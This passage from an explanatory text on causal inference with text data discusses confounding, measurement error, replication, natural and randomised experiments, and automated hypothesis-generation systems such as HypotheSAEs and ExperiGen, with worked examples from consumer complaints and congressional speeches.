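Pryzant and colleagues' first method trains a network to predict the outcome from the confounders alone, then adds the text to improve that prediction. Their second learns a representation of the text that predicts the outcome but is bad at predicting the confounders. They tried both on 189,486 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, looking for words that go with a timely response regardless of the financial product and type of issue. Ordinary regression picked "fargo", "wells" and "fdcpa", the initials of a debt-collection law. The first method picked "ma'am", "multiple", "submitted" and "honor", which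 they interpret as signs of respect and of a writer who has already tried to solve the problem. That is plausible, but "honor" could also come from complaints that a bank refused to honor an offer. They also didn't adjust for the company, which could affect both the wording and the speed of the response.

The score measures a causal effect only under strong assumptions. Among people with the same recorded confounders, the text a person writes must be unrelated to how their case would turn out with any given text. Swapping one text for another must also have the same effect on everyone with the same confounders. Even then, the paper's result applies to the whole text, not to a selected list of words.

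Egami and colleagues analysed 113,424 complaints from the same bureau, using 10% for discovery and 90% for estimation. Detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response, and complaints about debt collection were less likely to. Egami and colleagues treat the subject of the complaint as one of the causes under study, whereas Pryzant and colleagues treat it as a confounder. Both choices are valid, but they answer different questions, so researchers need to state the claim before deciding what to adjust for. Egami and colleagues also warn that their estimates could be biased, for example if members of minorities write about particular topics and also receive slower responses.

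### When adjustment fails

Adjustment requires comparable cases. Suppose a memory clinic accepts only patients who live with a carer. Its records can't show what would happen there to patients who live alone. A regression will still produce an estimate by extending the pattern from hospitals and home visits. The analyst should leave the clinic out and limit the claim to hospitals and home visits.

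The problem is harder to see when the confounder appears only in the text. Frailty may not have a separate field, so an analyst might adjust for it by giving the entire note to a model. But the note also records whether the person lives alone. Notes with identical text either all contain the phrase or all lack it, so the analyst can't compare notes that have it with notes that don't. Deleting the phrase first doesn't fully solve this, because "neighbour does her shopping" still indicates that she lives alone.

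*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of this field, describes a more workable approach in which the analyst measures the confounder separately, with a word list or a trained classifier. The analyst then adjusts for a frailty score, preferably taken from earlier documents, instead of the whole note. The weakness of this approach is measurement error. If a classifier guessed the source of each assessment in the table above and got a random 20% wrong, adjusting for its guesses would give a difference of 10.7 points instead of the correct 4, which removes only about a third of the bias.

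A single adjusted average can also hide opposite effects. For example, "lives alone" may signal independence among young disabled people but risk among people over 80. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, search for patterns within groups that the researcher chooses. One of their methods compares documents only with others from the same group and gives small groups more weight. They tested it on summaries of US bills with differences planted in them. When the relevant group was rare, its findings matched the planted differences with a score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary search. When a difference reversed direction between groups, only a method with a separate term for each group's effect recovered it.

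### Repeat it at another site

Records from a second region, with different forms and assessors, provide a much harder test than another random half of the same records. The analyst uses the same codebook and analysis plan but checks that the coding still works on the new forms. With only one claim to test, the significance threshold can return to 5%.

The claim fails if the difference clearly reverses or if the interval rules out any effect large enough to matter. A nonsignificant result alone may mean little. If the true difference is 4 points, a test at a site with 10,000 similar people would detect it about 96% of the time, but a test at a site with 2,000 only about 38% of the time.

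Replication doesn't remove confounders that both regions share. If people who live alone apply later everywhere, the difference will appear everywhere.

### Editing the note and changing the household

Two quite different experiments are possible at this point.

To test the model claim, the analyst replaces "lives alone" with "lives with her husband" in a few hundred notes, leaves everything else the same and runs the classifier again. The analyst also makes harmless edits, such as changing the name of a street, to see how much the output moves just because the text has changed. If replacing the phrase moves the output no more than these edits do, the model claim fails, at least for these notes. The experiment doesn't test the domain claim, because editing a note doesn't change the patient's living situation.

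**Changing a circumstance tests whether it affects the outcome.** Researchers can't assign people to live alone, but they may find a situation close to random assignment. Suppose a city uses a lottery to allocate scarce places in shared housing for older people. After a year, 60% of the winners live with others, compared with 10% of the losers, and 27% of the winners have a high care grade, compared with 30% of the losers. The lottery changed the household of half the winners, so for those people, living with others reduced the rate of high care grades by an estimated 3/0.5, or 6 percentage points.

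Such a natural experiment assumes that the lottery affects care needs only through company at home, which would be false if the shared houses also had lifts and nursing staff. It also needs many people. With 500 in each group, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,550 people per group. If a large enough lottery shows no difference, the claim that living alone increases need should be rejected, regardless of the phrase's rank.

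**Randomised texts** are useful for testing claims about readers. Researchers could give assessors the same file with either "lives alone" or "lives with her daughter", chosen at random, and ask for a grade. Higher grades for "lives alone" would support the rival explanation that assessors are more generous to people who live alone. The experiment would not test whether living alone affects health.

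According to Egami and colleagues, each reader's response in such an experiment must depend only on the text that reader sees, texts must be assigned at random, and every version must have some chance of appearing. When the texts differ in more than one way, the experiment also needs an assumption called sufficiency, which is that anything else in the texts that affects readers is unrelated, on average, to the feature under study. In their example, researchers vary whether a candidate's biography mentions military service. If some of the biographies that mention service also mention a dishonourable discharge, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of service. Changing only a few words in otherwise identical texts makes the assumption easier to defend.

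### Systems that propose and check hypotheses

Several recent systems automate the early steps. HypotheSAEs, the method from Movva and colleagues, works as follows:

1. **Describe.** Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each text's embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas.
2. **Select.** Use a regression to keep the 20 features that best predict the outcome.
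3. **Name.** Show a language model texts in which a feature is strong or weak, and ask it for a description such as "asks a question directly to the reader".
4. **Check.** Have a language model label new texts for each description, and test all 20 together with a threshold of 0.05/20.

The table shows how many of the 20 hypotheses for each dataset passed, compared with a topic model (BERTopic) and two systems that rely more heavily on language models.

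| Method | Headline clicks | Restaurant ratings | Party of a speaker in Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Passing means that the pattern recurs in new texts from the same collection, which supports a corpus claim, but the pattern may still be small or uninformative. For one hypothesis that passed, the share of Republican speakers differs by only 1 percentage point between speeches that discuss economic growth and speeches that don't. Another, that restaurant reviews criticising the service have lower ratings, nearly restates the outcome.

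The headline data are stronger because a website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The difference in clicks between two headlines is therefore causal, but attributing it to one feature, such as a mention of surprise, still requires sufficiency.

*Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and treats those concepts as "hypotheses for further study". *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for generating many such hypotheses and testing them on an equally large scale. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) also begins by shortlisting features that correlate with a labelled concept.

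The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker and was one of the 15 patterns that passed for Congress. Sengupta and colleagues investigated it with ExperiGen, a system in which one language-model agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them by writing and running code. The phrase is a routine way to move business along, and members of the majority party used it about 3.2 times as often as members of the minority. About 95% of the speeches in their data came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the model included majority status, the coefficient for party fell from 0.30 to 0.02, and the association reversed in a Congress with a Democratic majority.

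The speeches Movva and colleagues analyzed all came from 2005–07, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Party and majority status coincided in those data, so no adjustment could have separated them, and a new random sample from the same period would have shown the same pattern. The confounding became visible only with speeches from another period.

Across ten tasks, ExperiGen produced 157 significant hypotheses, compared with 76 for HypotheSAEs and 37 for HypoGeniC. Unlike a result such as 45 out of 60, these counts don't measure the share of tested hypotheses that held up. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's and 20–25% of the other systems'.

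However, its correction for multiple tests during the search covers only the successive versions of one idea, not all the ideas tried, so the later check on held-out data is essential. The testing agent also makes mistakes. On published hypotheses that required adjustment for other variables, the default model reached the right verdict 60% of the time, and the best model tested 80%.

Sengupta and colleagues tested one hypothesis in a randomised experiment, though it concerned the design of web forms, not text. In past data, centred forms with a soft shadow had 3.8 times the sign-up rate of other forms. A company then split its page traffic evenly between its usual design and the new one, and got about 15,100 sign-ups from the new design compared with 3,400 from the usual one. This is good evidence that the new design increases sign-ups on that company's site, but since the experiment changed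 the whole design at once, it can't show how much of the increase came from the shadow.
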